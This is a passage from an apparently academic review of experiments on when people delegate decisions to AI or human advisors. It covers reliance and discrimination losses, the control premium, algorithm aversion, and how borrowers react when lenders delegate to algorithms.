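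The ratios are still based on hindsight. Guo and colleagues use Fok and Weld's distinction between *outcome-graded* reliance, which depends on whether the advice was right, and *strategy-graded* reliance, which depends on whether following it had the better expected outcome.

Grading decisions by their outcomes can even lead researchers to mistake under-reliance for over-reliance. When a person with an AI does worse than the AI alone, she would have done better by always following it, which suggests under-reliance. But Guo and colleagues note that in several such studies, researchers diagnosed over-reliance because they traced most of the lost performance to people accepting wrong recommendations.

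### Following too much or following at the wrong times

A change that makes people follow an AI more often will tend to raise relative AI reliance and lower relative self-reliance, even if they are no better at telling good advice from bad. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations that included examples had higher relative AI reliance than those who saw only which features had influenced the AI, and lower relative self-reliance than those who saw no explanation. The first effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 32.9%, and the second from 1.0% to 24.6%.

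A single overall score can hide this trade-off. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and people follow 70% of its advice, whether it is right or wrong. They follow right advice or reject wrong advice on 62% of questions (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30%). If an explanation persuades them to follow 80% of all advice, the score rises to 68%, although they are no better at spotting mistakes.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that adding explanations increased overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 points with another. But when the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper therefore warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

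Guo and colleagues separate the two problems in terms of payoffs. They start from the *reliance level*, which is how often a person follows the AI when it disagrees with her first answer. They then compare four scores:

- *R*₀, the rational baseline: the score from always following the AI or always following one's own first answer, whichever is better
- *R*, the rational benchmark: the best score that anyone could expect by choosing between the two answers case by case, given the information available
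- *Rᵐ*, the mis-reliant benchmark: the best score that anyone could expect while following the AI exactly as often as this person did
- *B*, the person's actual score

reliance loss = (*R* − *Rᵐ*) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

discrimination loss = (*Rᵐ* − *B*) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall. Discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions.

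Suppose Anna and Ben each answer 100 questions that have two possible answers. Each of them agrees with the AI on 60 questions, and the shared answer is right on 50 of those. On the 40 questions where they disagree, the AI labels 20 of its answers "sure", of which 16 are right, and 20 "unsure", of which 4 are right. Anna, Ben and the AI would each score 70 alone, so *R*₀ is 70. The best anyone could do is follow the AI's "sure" answers and keep their own answer when the AI's is labeled "unsure". That gives 50 + 16 + 16 right answers, so *R* is 82.

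Anna follows 15 of the "sure" answers and 5 of the "unsure" ones. Ben follows all 20 of the "sure" answers and 10 of the "unsure" ones. We assume the answers they follow are right as often as the others with the same label.

| | Best use of the labels | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance level | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Score out of 100 | 82 | 76 | 76 |
| Relative AI reliance | 80% | 65% | 90% |
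| Relative self-reliance | 80% | 65% | 40% |
| Reliance loss | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Discrimination loss | 0% | 50% | 0% |

Anna and Ben have the same score but need different help. Ben uses the labels but follows the AI too often, so he should ignore more of its "unsure" answers. Anna follows the AI exactly as often as she should, and telling her to trust it more, or to trust it less, would not help unless she also learned to use the labels. She neither over-relies nor under-relies by Guo and colleagues' definition, although she accepted wrong advice seven times and rejected right advice seven times. The best possible strategy scores only 80% on each of Schemmer and colleagues' ratios, because the labels are sometimes misleading.

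Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three earlier experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues gave people AI help with questions from a law-school admission test. They found that explanations did not improve people's results, and suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but that correcting this would have helped little because most of the shortfall came from following it on the wrong questions.

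In the second, Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a perfectly rational person would have gained almost nothing by also considering her own answers. Participants in every condition would have done better by always following the AI. When *R* and *R*₀ are this close, the two losses are hard to interpret because the formulas divide by a number near zero.

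In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the AI's immediately, but a slightly higher discrimination loss.

The framework's weak point is its estimate of *R*. Each case in these experiments can involve a different combination of facts and answers, so there may be no repeated cases from which to learn how often the AI is right. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues assumed that a rational person would have known the observed outcomes. This comes close to judging by hindsight and overstates how well anyone could have done. They also ran a version that groups similar cases, and report that it supported their conclusions.

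### What researchers currently measure

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people answer before they saw the advice, which allows calculations of this kind. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, which does not show how a person responded to good and bad advice. Thirteen measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance.

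Measures of over-reliance can differ in their denominators as well as their definitions. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides the number of correct answers abandoned for wrong advice by all initial disagreements, including those where the AI was right. Ben accepted the AI's advice in 12 of the 20 disagreements where it was wrong, a rate of 60%, but this formula gives 12 ÷ 40, or 30%. If the AI had been wrong in only 10 of the 40 disagreements and Ben had still accepted 60% of its wrong advice, his measured over-reliance would have fallen to 15%. Their formula for under-reliance uses the same denominator, so it has the same problem.

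Raees and Papangelis recommend that researchers agree on standard measures, but none of the objective measures they define accounts for how serious a mistake is.

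## Why do people keep such decisions, and is it a mistake?

Overconfidence explained only about a fifth of the control premium on gain trials in the 2017 experiment, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues attributed the rest, by elimination, to the value people place on choosing. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, warn against treating whatever an experiment leaves unexplained as a preference, because it could also come from measurement error or an unmeasured cause. A better test is to remove the practical reasons for keeping a decision and see whether people still pay to keep it.

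### Paying for control itself

The most obvious practical reason is that a person expects to do better than the delegate. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) measured that expectation separately in *The Control Premium*, and their 2012 working paper of the same title describes the procedure. Each participant and an anonymous partner were about to take different ten-question quizzes of logic puzzles. The participant looked at every question from both quizzes for 15 seconds, then estimated how likely she was to answer hers correctly and how likely her partner was to answer his.

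She then made ten bets. In each, she chose between winning $20 if she answered a particular question correctly and winning $20 if her partner correctly answered one of his. The screen showed the two probabilities she had stated but not the questions, so she had no new information to change her estimates. She had to take the quiz either way, so betting on her partner saved no work.

Participants bet on themselves 64.9% of the time, although their own estimates justified doing so only 56.4% of the time. The average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of her expected winnings to keep control of her pay.

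Participants varied widely around that average. According to the working paper, more than 80% of them bet on themselves whenever the expected cost was below some personal limit. The most common limit was zero, as it would be for someone interested only in money. More than a quarter of participants would pay to bet on themselves, and some would pay to bet on their partner.

Owens and colleagues suspected that their method understated the premium, because few people like to bet on themselves when the screen shows that their partner has the better chance. They tested this on 22 more participants, who saw the questions but never stated probabilities. These participants bet on themselves significantly more often, but without their estimates we can't tell whether they valued control more or were more overconfident.

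Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) studied the right to make a decision for a project that affected more than one person, and inferred the value of this right from the monetary consequences of the outcomes participants accepted. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023), in *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, an earlier version of their paper, say this experiment inspired their work but object that it did not isolate the wish to decide for oneself. Because whoever held the right also influenced somebody else's pay, participants may partly have valued power over another person.

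Freundt and colleagues removed the practical benefits of choosing by offering people two options they liked equally. Participants first made ten choices between two lotteries. In every choice, Lottery A had a 75% chance of paying 1,600 points and otherwise paid 600. Lottery B paid either 600 points or a larger prize, with equal probability. A computer program varied the larger prize between choices to find the amount that made the participant indifferent between A and B. She then decided, at a series of prices, whether to pay to choose between these two lotteries herself or let another participant choose for her. Some prices were negative, meaning she would receive a bonus for choosing herself.

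If she likes the lotteries equally, she loses nothing when somebody else picks one, even if that person is careless or knows nothing about her tastes. So if she is willing to pay to choose for herself, she must be paying for something other than a better lottery.

This reasoning depends on participants being indifferent. Those who ended up choosing for themselves took lottery A 49.3% of the time and lottery B 50.7% of the time. Indifference would produce an even split, but so would a group in which half strongly preferred A and half strongly preferred B. The 49% of participants whose earlier choices were the most consistent provide better evidence, because their indifference points were the most precise. They would pay 76 points on average to choose for themselves, slightly more than the 67 points for the whole group.

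Freundt and colleagues repeated the experiment in a laboratory, with students and higher stakes, and again online, with a coin toss replacing the other participant.

| | Online, person chooses | Laboratory, person chooses | Online, coin chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,422 | 123 | 195 |
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 45.5% | 46.7% |
| Would pay nothing either way | 19.1% | 31.7% | 22.1% |
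| Would pay not to choose | 27.1% | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Average price for choosing | 67 points | 43 points | 33 points |

In the main experiment, the average price was 5% of what lottery A was worth. People who wanted to choose would pay 14% on average, while the substantial minority who wanted to avoid choosing would pay 9% to have somebody else choose.

These premiums are far smaller than the one in the shapes task, where participants gave up £3.15 to keep a choice worth £5, or 63%. A 5% premium would have been only 25p, and even a 15% premium only 75p. Overconfidence accounts for another 65p. The tasks differ too much to subtract these amounts exactly, but a pure taste for choosing probably explains only part of what Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues measured. Participants' doubts about the success rates on the screen may explain some of the rest. The small sums at stake are a less convincing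 explanation, because sums were also small in the online lottery experiment, where 67 points were worth less than 7p.

### A person, a coin or a draw

Someone who pays to choose may enjoy choosing, or may object to another person choosing for her. A coin toss helps separate these motives because it takes the choice away from her without giving it to anyone else.

The average price for choosing was half as large when a coin replaced the human delegate. Among the participants with the most consistent earlier choices, it was only 15 points, not significantly different from zero. Much of the price may therefore reflect an objection to depending on another person. However, Freundt and colleagues ran the main experiment in 2021 and 2022 and the coin version in 2023, so they did not randomly assign people to one or the other. The laboratory students also had a human delegate, yet their price was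 closer to the coin group's than to the main online group's.

Meemann drew a different conclusion from a similar experiment. She also offered people lotteries they liked equally, and varied whether another person or chance was involved. She found that people valued the right to decide mainly because they wanted to determine their own outcomes. Disliking other people's interference mattered only when the lotteries involved losses. This is hard to reconcile with the coin result, because both lotteries in Freundt and colleagues' experiment could only add to a participant's pay.

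Estache and colleagues let participants choose between being paid for their own answer to a task and being paid for a particular partner's. Participants showed the usual preference for their own answer. The preference disappeared when the alternative was a draw that picked one of the two answers with equal probability. Estache and colleagues suggest that people resist delegation less when they still contribute to the choice, even if only by chance.

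*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* offers the related explanation that people want to have contributed to the result. That would also explain why people who reject a far more accurate algorithm will accept one whose forecast they can slightly alter.

But a draw between two answers also differs from ordinary delegation in that no particular person takes over. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by adding a draw between two partners' answers, with no answer from the participant. The coin toss between lotteries came close to this, and on average people still paid a little to avoid it. That slightly favours the idea that contributing matters, although picking a lottery is very different from solving a task.

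### Being overruled

The delegates in these experiments gained nothing by acting against the participant's wishes, but employees and advisers often have interests of their own and may use their authority to pursue them. *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) studied this conflict in a game between a "principal" and an "agent".

The pair had to pick one of 36 cards. One card lay face up and paid each player 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one paid the principal 40 points and the agent a smaller amount, another paid the agent 40 and the principal a smaller amount, and the rest paid nothing. The principal first chose whether to keep the right to pick or give it irrevocably to the agent. Both players then decided how much to spend on searching, and the more a player spent, the more likely that player was to learn what every card paid. The player without the right to pick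 could only recommend a card.

An agent who can pick his own best card has more reason to search for it. Delegating therefore benefits the principal if the agent's best card pays her nearly as much as her own best card, but not if it pays her much less. Fehr and colleagues ran four versions of the experiment with different payoffs.

| Agent's best card pays principal | Principal's best card pays agent | Principal should | Principals who delegated | Principal's average earnings if she kept control | Principal's average earnings if she delegated |
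|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | Keep | 16.3% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 20 | Keep | 13.9% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 35 | 35 | Delegate | 35.5% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | Delegate | 42.7% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

Principals failed to delegate on about 62% of the occasions when they should have, and delegated on 15% of the occasions when they should have retained agency. The first error was about four times as frequent, a smaller imbalance than in 2017 but in the same direction. The earnings of principals who delegated are an imperfect guide to what the others would have gained by delegating, because principals chose for themselves whether to delegate.

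Pessimism about the agents does not explain the result. Fehr and colleagues asked principals how hard they expected the agent to search, with and without the right to pick. By their own estimates, principals who kept control when the agent's best card paid them 35 would usually have earned more on average by delegating. This was true of 68% of kept decisions when the principal's best card paid the agent 35, and of 92% when it paid the agent 20.

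Principals may also keep decisions because they dislike being overruled. Sometimes, after a principal delegated, both players learned what the cards paid, and the agent ignored her recommendation and picked his own best card. At other times, only the agent learned the payoffs, and he picked the same card. The card paid the principal the same amount in both cases, but she was less likely to delegate in the next round if the agent had overruled her. Regression estimates put the difference at roughly 13 to 22 percentage points, depending on which versions of the game and which other influences are included.

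In another version, principals who delegated never learned what the cards paid, so agents could not overrule them. These principals delegated significantly more often than those in a version where delegating was more profitable but the agent could overrule them. Fehr and colleagues think this is because people want to avoid regret. An overruled principal knows which card she would have picked and that it would have paid her more. Annoyance with the agent could also explain the difference.

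Neither feeling can explain much of the 2017 result. Participants in the shapes task had no private knowledge for an advisor to ignore, and they did not see the outcomes of individual choices, so they could not find out that they would have done better alone.

### Misjudging one's own ability

Overconfidence seems to matter more in tasks that require skill. In the working paper on quiz bets, participants bet on themselves 59.9% of the time, compared with 50% if their beliefs had been accurate. Owens and colleagues attributed 66% of this difference to overconfidence and 34% to a preference for control. Overconfidence has a smaller share in the published figures, about 43% if accurate beliefs would still have led to 50%. On that assumption, overconfidence explains the rise from 50% to 56.4%, and the control premium explains the rise from 56.4% to 64.9%. Even 43% is about twice overconfidence's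 share of the premium on gain trials in the shapes task, where participants had already seen 120 outcomes and had no real skill to overrate.

A person can also know how good she is overall without knowing which cases she gets right. Suppose someone has to classify 100 photographs. She would get 70 right, and an AI would get 80 right. She is right 90% of the time on 40 of the photographs and about 57% of the time on the other 60, while the AI is right 80% of the time on both groups. She should therefore keep the decision on the first 40 and delegate the other 60.

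If she can tell the groups apart, she keeps the 40 photographs she is good at and gets 36 of them right. The AI gets 48 of the other 60 right, for a total of 84, which is better than either could do alone. If she cannot tell the groups apart and keeps 40 photographs at random, she gets about 28 of those right. The total falls to 76, and she would have done better to delegate everything.

In the random case, she keeps about 24 of the 60 photographs she should delegate and delegates about 24 of the 40 she should keep. Poor knowledge of one's own strengths therefore causes both errors and, unlike overconfidence, does not by itself explain why people keep too many decisions. Fügener and colleagues (2022) concluded that people in their study, who could delegate image classification to an AI, delegated badly because they could not judge which images they could classify themselves.

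### Not knowing how good the delegate is

Many people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, which economists call *ambiguity aversion*. A person usually knows more about her own abilities than about a stranger's, so she may keep a decision to avoid relying on someone whose quality she can't judge. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues mention this as a possible cause of the control premium but did not test it. Their participants saw each advisor's success rate, so they had little to be unsure about unless they doubted the figure.

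Owens and colleagues tested whether unknown odds were the main reason people bet on themselves, by varying what participants knew about their partners. Some participants saw only the partner's quiz question. Others also saw the partner's estimate of his chance of answering it correctly. A third group saw this estimate, his score on a preliminary quiz, and the share of earlier participants who had answered the question correctly. If unknown odds were the main reason, the premium should have been smaller for participants who knew more, but the study found little evidence of this. However, even the best-informed participants still had to guess at the odds, so the test only reduced the uncertainty.

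Freundt and colleagues' experiment comes closer to removing uncertainty about the delegate, because a participant who likes two lotteries equally need not worry about which one the delegate will pick. Participants still paid to choose, so this uncertainty cannot be the only reason for a control premium. It may matter much more outside the laboratory, where an investor often has no reliable record of an adviser's past results. No experiment described here measures how many decisions people keep for that reason.

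### When is a kept decision a mistake?

Whether keeping a decision is a mistake depends on why the person kept it. An overconfident investor wants the higher return and believes she will get it by picking her own fund. If she learned how good her picks really were, she would wish she had delegated. Her choice is reasonable given what she believes, but it is a mistake by her own standards because the belief is false. The same is true of someone who keeps the wrong photographs instead of delegating them because she doesn't know which ones she is good at.

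An investor who enjoys picking funds and knows that it costs her £100 a year may not be making a mistake, just as spending money on a hobby isn't usually considered one. Owens and colleagues point out that financial losses from mistaken beliefs clearly make people worse off, while losses from a preference for control may not. The same reasoning applies to people who dislike choosing. Suppose one of them hands over a decision that she would have made better herself. Under the benchmark, this counts as a failure to retain agency, but she may think the relief is worth the money.

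However, a taste for control does not justify keeping every decision. If picking funds is worth £40 a year to the investor, she is right to turn down an adviser who would earn her £30 more and wrong to turn down one who would earn her £100 more. But it is hard to find out how much she values choosing. If researchers infer this from the money she gave up, every decision she keeps will appear worth keeping, and failure to delegate becomes impossible by definition. They need to measure her taste for control separately, as Freundt and colleagues did, and then ask whether it is large enough to explain what she gave up.

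Even a separate measurement may not show that choosing makes people better off. Participants in Freundt and colleagues' study stated their prices after learning that somebody else might choose for them. A participant might pay to prevent this when asked, but she might have been just as happy if the other person had picked a lottery and nobody had asked her.

In the card game, dislike of being overruled is a weaker excuse for keeping control than it first appears. A principal could delegate and spend nothing on searching. She would then never learn which card was best for her, so the agent could not overrule her. Fehr and colleagues calculated what principals would have expected to earn this way, given their beliefs about the agents. When the agent's best card paid the principal 35 and her best card paid the agent 20, 75% of the principals' decisions to keep control would have been less profitable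 than delegating this way. These principals could have expected to earn more without being overruled. Some may not have thought of this, and others may have disliked giving up control for different reasons.

Someone who keeps a decision because she doesn't know how good the delegate is can be acting sensibly if he might do worse than she would. Her choice is more questionable when delegating clearly has a higher expected payoff and only the exact odds are uncertain. If she wants to earn as much as possible, she should then delegate, and better information about the delegate may help her do so.

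A comparison of immediate payoffs also leaves out some benefits of choosing for oneself. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that people may value choosing because it helps them learn which actions bring rewards. Suppose an investor's own picks would earn her £500 this year, and practice would raise that amount by £60 each year, while an adviser would leave her with £600 every year. By choosing for herself, she would earn £140 less over the first two years but £240 more over the next three, so she would be £100 ahead after five years. A benchmark based on each year's earnings alone would class her first two decisions as failures to delegate.

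This defence holds only if there is something to learn and feedback to learn it from. Participants in the shapes task had neither, although some may have hoped to find a pattern. Where practice helps, a person can often get enough by keeping only some of her decisions.

Practice can also preserve a skill that a person will need if an automated system fails or if she has to check its work. Accountability can be another reason to keep a decision, since a doctor or public official may find it easier to justify a decision she made herself. The experiments described here do not measure these benefits, so they do not show how often an apparent failure to delegate is a good decision for these reasons.

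### Habit and the cost to other people

A taste for control may also be a habit that persists where it no longer helps. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that people have come to enjoy choosing because what they choose for themselves usually suits them better than what others choose for them. The researchers acknowledge that wanting to choose, though a useful rule of thumb, can lead to serious mistakes. In the shapes task, no shape could suit a participant's needs better than another, so participants may have still valued choice without the usual reason for valuing it.

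If the taste is only a habit, we might expect people to give it up as they gain experience. Fehr and colleagues ran a version of their card game with 50 rounds instead of ten and a larger reward for delegating. Delegation increased during the first 25 rounds but levelled off, and principals delegated only 56.5% of the time in the last 25. The half of the principals who were less inclined to delegate did so in just 11% of those rounds.

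Inexperience is therefore not the whole explanation, but a habit can be as persistent as a considered preference. A principal who rarely delegates also has little chance to learn how much she would earn by delegating. A more direct test would be to show people how much they lost by keeping control and then ask whether they would do it again. If they would, their choice would be harder to call a mistake.

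People's approval of their own decision to keep control doesn't show that it was right if someone else also loses by it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues note that the argument for letting people choose for themselves assumes that no third party's interests are at stake. In the card game, the agent's interests often were. When the agent's best card paid the principal 35 points and the principal's best card paid the agent 20, agents earned an average of 15.9 points if the principal kept control and 18.1 if she delegated. The pair together earned 34.3 points when she kept control and 44.7 when she delegated. A principal may have found control worth her own losses, but the agent also lost money and gained no control.

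The same objection applies to a doctor who trusts her own diagnosis over that of a more accurate program because she likes to decide. Her patients bear the extra errors. When someone decides for others, the benchmark should therefore compare the outcomes for the people affected and leave out the decision-maker's enjoyment. The doctor's need for practice can still count, because future patients will benefit from her skill. But the patients she practises on take the additional risk, and they may not be the ones who benefit.

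## Does it matter whether the advisor is a person or an algorithm?

A doctor who trusts her own diagnosis over a more accurate program's might trust it just as firmly over a more accurate colleague's. People delegated too few decisions both to the algorithms in the 2017 experiment and to the human agents in the card game, which suggests a common cause. But the size of the error could still depend on the kind of advisor, and the two best-known papers on the subject appear to disagree even about whether people avoid algorithms or prefer them.

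### Aversion and appreciation

The papers conflict less than their titles suggest, because Dietvorst and colleagues studied what happens after people have watched an algorithm make mistakes. In the first of their five studies, 361 participants forecast how well business-school students had done, and a statistical model made the same forecasts from the same information. One group first saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, a second made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

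Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. They suggest that a driver who picks a slow route will usually dismiss the mistake, but might hesitate to use her satnav again if it had picked that route.

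A wish to keep control cannot fully explain why people avoid a model after seeing it err. In the fourth study, all 354 people chose between the model and another participant, so they gave up the decision either way. Seeing the model err still made them less likely to choose it.

Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 experiments who had not yet seen the model's forecasts either preferred the model to the human or were indifferent between them. They object that later papers cite the 2015 results as proof of a general aversion to algorithms. Their own participants had not seen the algorithm perform either. In three experiments, they gave people an average of earlier participants' estimates and truthfully described it as coming either from other people or from an algorithm.

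| Task | Participants | Weight on "algorithm" | Weight on "other people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 45% | 30% |
| Forecast songs' chart positions | 215 | 37% | 21% |
| Predict whom a stranger would find attractive | 286 | 38% | 26% |

Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the romantic experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to put 14 percentage points more weight on the human advice, but people put more weight on the algorithmic advice.

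The two papers also differ in what they compared the algorithm with. To test whether this mattered, Logg and colleagues borrowed a task from Dietvorst and colleagues in which people estimate how a US state ranks for airline passengers. They told 403 participants about a statistical model and asked which estimate should determine their bonus. The model was chosen by 88% of those who could otherwise use another participant's estimate, compared with 66% of those who could otherwise use their own. Participants' confidence in the model was about the same in both groups (3.80 and 3.72), but they had more confidence in their own estimate (2.86) than in another participant's (2.53).

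Some of what looks like aversion to algorithms is therefore attachment to one's own judgment. The experiment cannot show how much, because no participant chose between their own estimate and another person's. The confidence ratings suggest that far fewer participants would have handed the decision to a person than the 66% who handed it to the model. If so, the 34% who turned down the model were probably objecting to delegation rather than to algorithms.

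Neither paper says much about failure to retain agency. The model outperformed the humans in all of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, so for most participants the only possible error was to reject the model.

People can also prefer algorithms and still use them too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told 671 people either that their advice came from one person picked at random from a pool of 314 or that it came from an algorithm based on the estimates of all 314. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have given the person's advice a weight of 50% and the algorithm's 100%. They gave them 24% and 34%. Participants relied more on the algorithm, but they underweighted its advice by 66 points, compared with 26 for the person's.

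Logg and colleagues gave the same advice to 70 US national-security professionals and 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either a person or an algorithm, and when it came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

### The same people with two kinds of agent

To find out whether people resist algorithms or delegation itself, a researcher has to let them choose between deciding themselves, delegating to a person, and delegating to an algorithm. In *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024) varied how much people earned for ceding control to an algorithm, which makes it possible to measure how strongly they prefer their own judgment. But because the experiment offered no human delegate, it can't show whether that preference comes from resistance to algorithms or to delegation.

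Suppose a participant gets 60% of forecasts right and earns £5 for each correct one, so her average forecast is worth £3. An algorithm gets 80% right, and she is offered a menu of payments from £3 to £6 for each correct forecast it makes. She would earn more on average by using the algorithm at any payment above £3.75, because 80% of £3.75 is £3. If she switches only at £4.50, she is demanding an expected £3.60 to give up a forecast worth £3, which is a control premium of 60p.

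A menu like this includes some decisions that are better kept and others that are better delegated, so it can in principle reveal both errors. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf report that participants used the algorithm too little. Telling participants how accurate it was made them more willing to rely on it, even where ceding control was the more costly option, but they still underused it. Not knowing the algorithm's accuracy therefore explains part of the underuse. The rest might come from distrust of algorithms or a dislike of delegating to anyone.

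Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf added a human delegate in their 2025 laboratory experiments. One experiment concerned hiring, which they describe as a social decision, and the other forecasting, an analytical one. The two also differed in the nature and number of decisions. In both, participants had money at stake and stated separately how willing they were to delegate to an AI agent and to a human agent. They delegated too little to both, even when they knew that the agents performed better, and were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human.

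This finding is about agents that were better than the participant, so it concerns failure to delegate. We can't infer from it whether people would also be quicker to hand a decision to a bad AI than to a bad human advisor.

Different objections to delegating would produce different patterns of choice. Suppose an investor's own picks would earn her £500. Her indifference points for the two agents might follow one of these patterns:

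| What she dislikes | Human agent | AI agent | If she could not keep the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up control | £600 | £600 | No preference |
| Giving up control, and algorithms | £600 | £640 | Prefers the human |
| Giving up control, and depending on people | £640 | £600 | Prefers the AI |

The average participant in the 2025 experiments resembled the case in the third row. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that distrust of algorithms is the main reason people refuse to delegate to them.

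The comparison does not prove that people don't distrust algorithms. An investor might demand £100 extra to give up control, plus another £20 if the agent is an AI, because she distrusts algorithms, or another £60 if it is human, because she dislikes depending on people. Her indifference points would be £620 for the AI and £660 for the human, so she too would appear to favour the AI. The comparison shows only that, on average, people's objections specific to the human agent outweighed those specific to the AI.

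Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that participants' reluctance to delegate to either agent is mostly a preference for making their own decisions. Overconfidence would produce the same reluctance, because participants who overrate themselves will turn down either agent. Learning that the agents performed better should have corrected some of this overconfidence, but a participant can accept that an agent beats most people and still think she is an exception.

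Having two agents to compare does not seem to change how people behave, at least when they are taking advice. When Logg and colleagues let 52 people choose between advice from an algorithm and advice from another participant, 75% chose the algorithm, in line with the results for people who had only one source.

### Depending on another person

In three studies reported in *Rise of the machines*, Candrian and Scherer (2022) found that people preferred to delegate to AI agents over human ones, especially when the decision involved losses. They suggest this might be because delegating to a person carries *social risk*, the risk of being let down by that person, which people may mind more than ordinary bad luck. If so, people should be most wary of human delegates when they have something to lose.

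In the third study, transparency about how the delegate would decide made people more willing to delegate to a human but not to an AI. An explanation may reassure people that a human delegate is neither careless nor selfish, while they might not have suspected an AI of being either. Alternatively, people may already have been so willing to delegate to the AI that transparency could not increase their willingness much.

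Meemann's lottery experiment fits this account, since her participants minded other people's interference only when they could lose money. The 2016 draft of the shapes experiment fits it less well. Its participants believed their advisors were people, but they failed to delegate only one or two percentage points more often on loss trials than on gain trials. However, they had little reason to fear being let down, because they saw each advisor's success rate.

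People also care how much control they keep, whether they delegate to a person or an algorithm. *Beyond algorithm aversion* reports three conjoint analysis experiments with 841 participants in total. Participants chose between human and algorithmic decision-makers that offered different amounts of control and different benefits, and the researchers inferred from these choices how much each feature counted. The experiments found little evidence that people avoid algorithms by default. Both control and benefits influenced the choices, but their relative importance depended on the context, so a control premium measured in investment decisions may not predict choices about dating well.

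The choices suggest that better results from an algorithm can make up for a loss of control. *Beyond algorithm aversion* also notes that some earlier studies gave people unequal information about the expertise or accuracy of the algorithm and the human, which biased the comparison in favour of the human.

People also treat some algorithms differently from others. In the lottery experiments by Suraci, Cubitt, Starmer and a co-researcher, mentioned earlier, the algorithm that tried to predict people's preferences was less popular than the one that maximised expected value. Dissatisfaction with the algorithms' choices was not a main cause of the difference. Participants mostly stuck to their decision to delegate or not from round to round. After a lottery paid nothing, they were more likely to abandon the algorithm that followed their preferences, but not the one that maximised expected value.

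That result narrows the claim that people punish algorithms for mistakes. A lottery that pays nothing may look like bad luck if the algorithm was only meant to maximise expected value, but like a misjudgment if it was meant to match the participant's preferences. Dietvorst and colleagues' model was also meant to produce a particular correct answer, so its misses were plainly errors.

### Decisions that people would rather not make

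In the cases so far, people were reluctant to delegate even though they had something to gain from it. When a decision is unpleasant, they may want to avoid making it themselves. Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave people a choice of this kind in *Trusting machines with morality*, which reports two online experiments with 5,639 participants in total.

Participants decided which of two charities would receive a donation in their name. By default, $5 would go to the Against Malaria Foundation, enough for a mosquito net for one child. They could switch to a $7 donation to Helen Keller International, enough for vitamin A supplements for seven children. Both options reduce young children's risk of dying. Participants could also delegate the choice, but then they would never learn which charity received the money. Some could delegate to an AI, and others to another participant, whose own choice would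 then apply to both of them. The researchers paid out the donation for one participant in ten.

People delegated significantly more often to the AI than to the other participant. In the first experiment, which had 800 participants, they did so both when choosing who would receive a donation and when choosing which donation to "destroy". The preference for AI also appeared in the second experiment, which used a representative sample. It did not differ between the two descriptions, which fits poorly with Candrian and Scherer's finding that losses strengthen the preference for AI, though here the loss would fall on somebody else.

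Earlier work by Bigman and Gray (2018) found widespread opposition to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. Hüholt and Szech, who cite this work, think that people see the matter differently when the decision is their own and they can escape responsibility for it. Their participants rated AI's moral abilities more highly when they had the option of delegating to it, particularly when the donation was real. The researchers had told them nothing about how the AI worked or how good it was, so they were free to believe what suited them.

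Hüholt and Szech's experiments don't measure errors, because neither charity was the correct choice. But they show a problem with judging delegation by what a person believes about the advisor. If wanting to avoid a decision leads people to overrate an AI, delegating will look right by their own estimate even when the AI is poor. People also delegate to other people to avoid responsibility, but a person's competence may be harder to exaggerate than that of a program nobody has described.

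### People on the receiving end

Many decisions affect people who can respond, and those people may care whether a person or a program decided. An investor who delegates the choice of a fund does not have this concern, because a fund cannot react to how it was chosen.

*Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) tested this with a modified trust game, in which a lender decides whether to provide money and the borrower then decides whether to repay. Lenders were more willing to delegate the lending decision to an algorithm than to a person. But borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated, especially to an algorithm, even though the financial incentives were the same in each case. Borrowers explained that the lender did not seem to have been very involved or made much effort.

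The benchmark for whether a lender should delegate has to include how borrowers react. Suppose a lender would earn £500 by choosing borrowers herself and £560 by letting an algorithm choose, provided borrowers repaid as reliably as before. If borrowers repay £80 less because she delegated, she earns £480 and should have kept the decision. A researcher who looked only at how well the algorithm picked borrowers would call her delegation correct, but it is a failure to retain agency. Because lenders are more willing to delegate to algorithms than to people, this error would be more common with algorithms.

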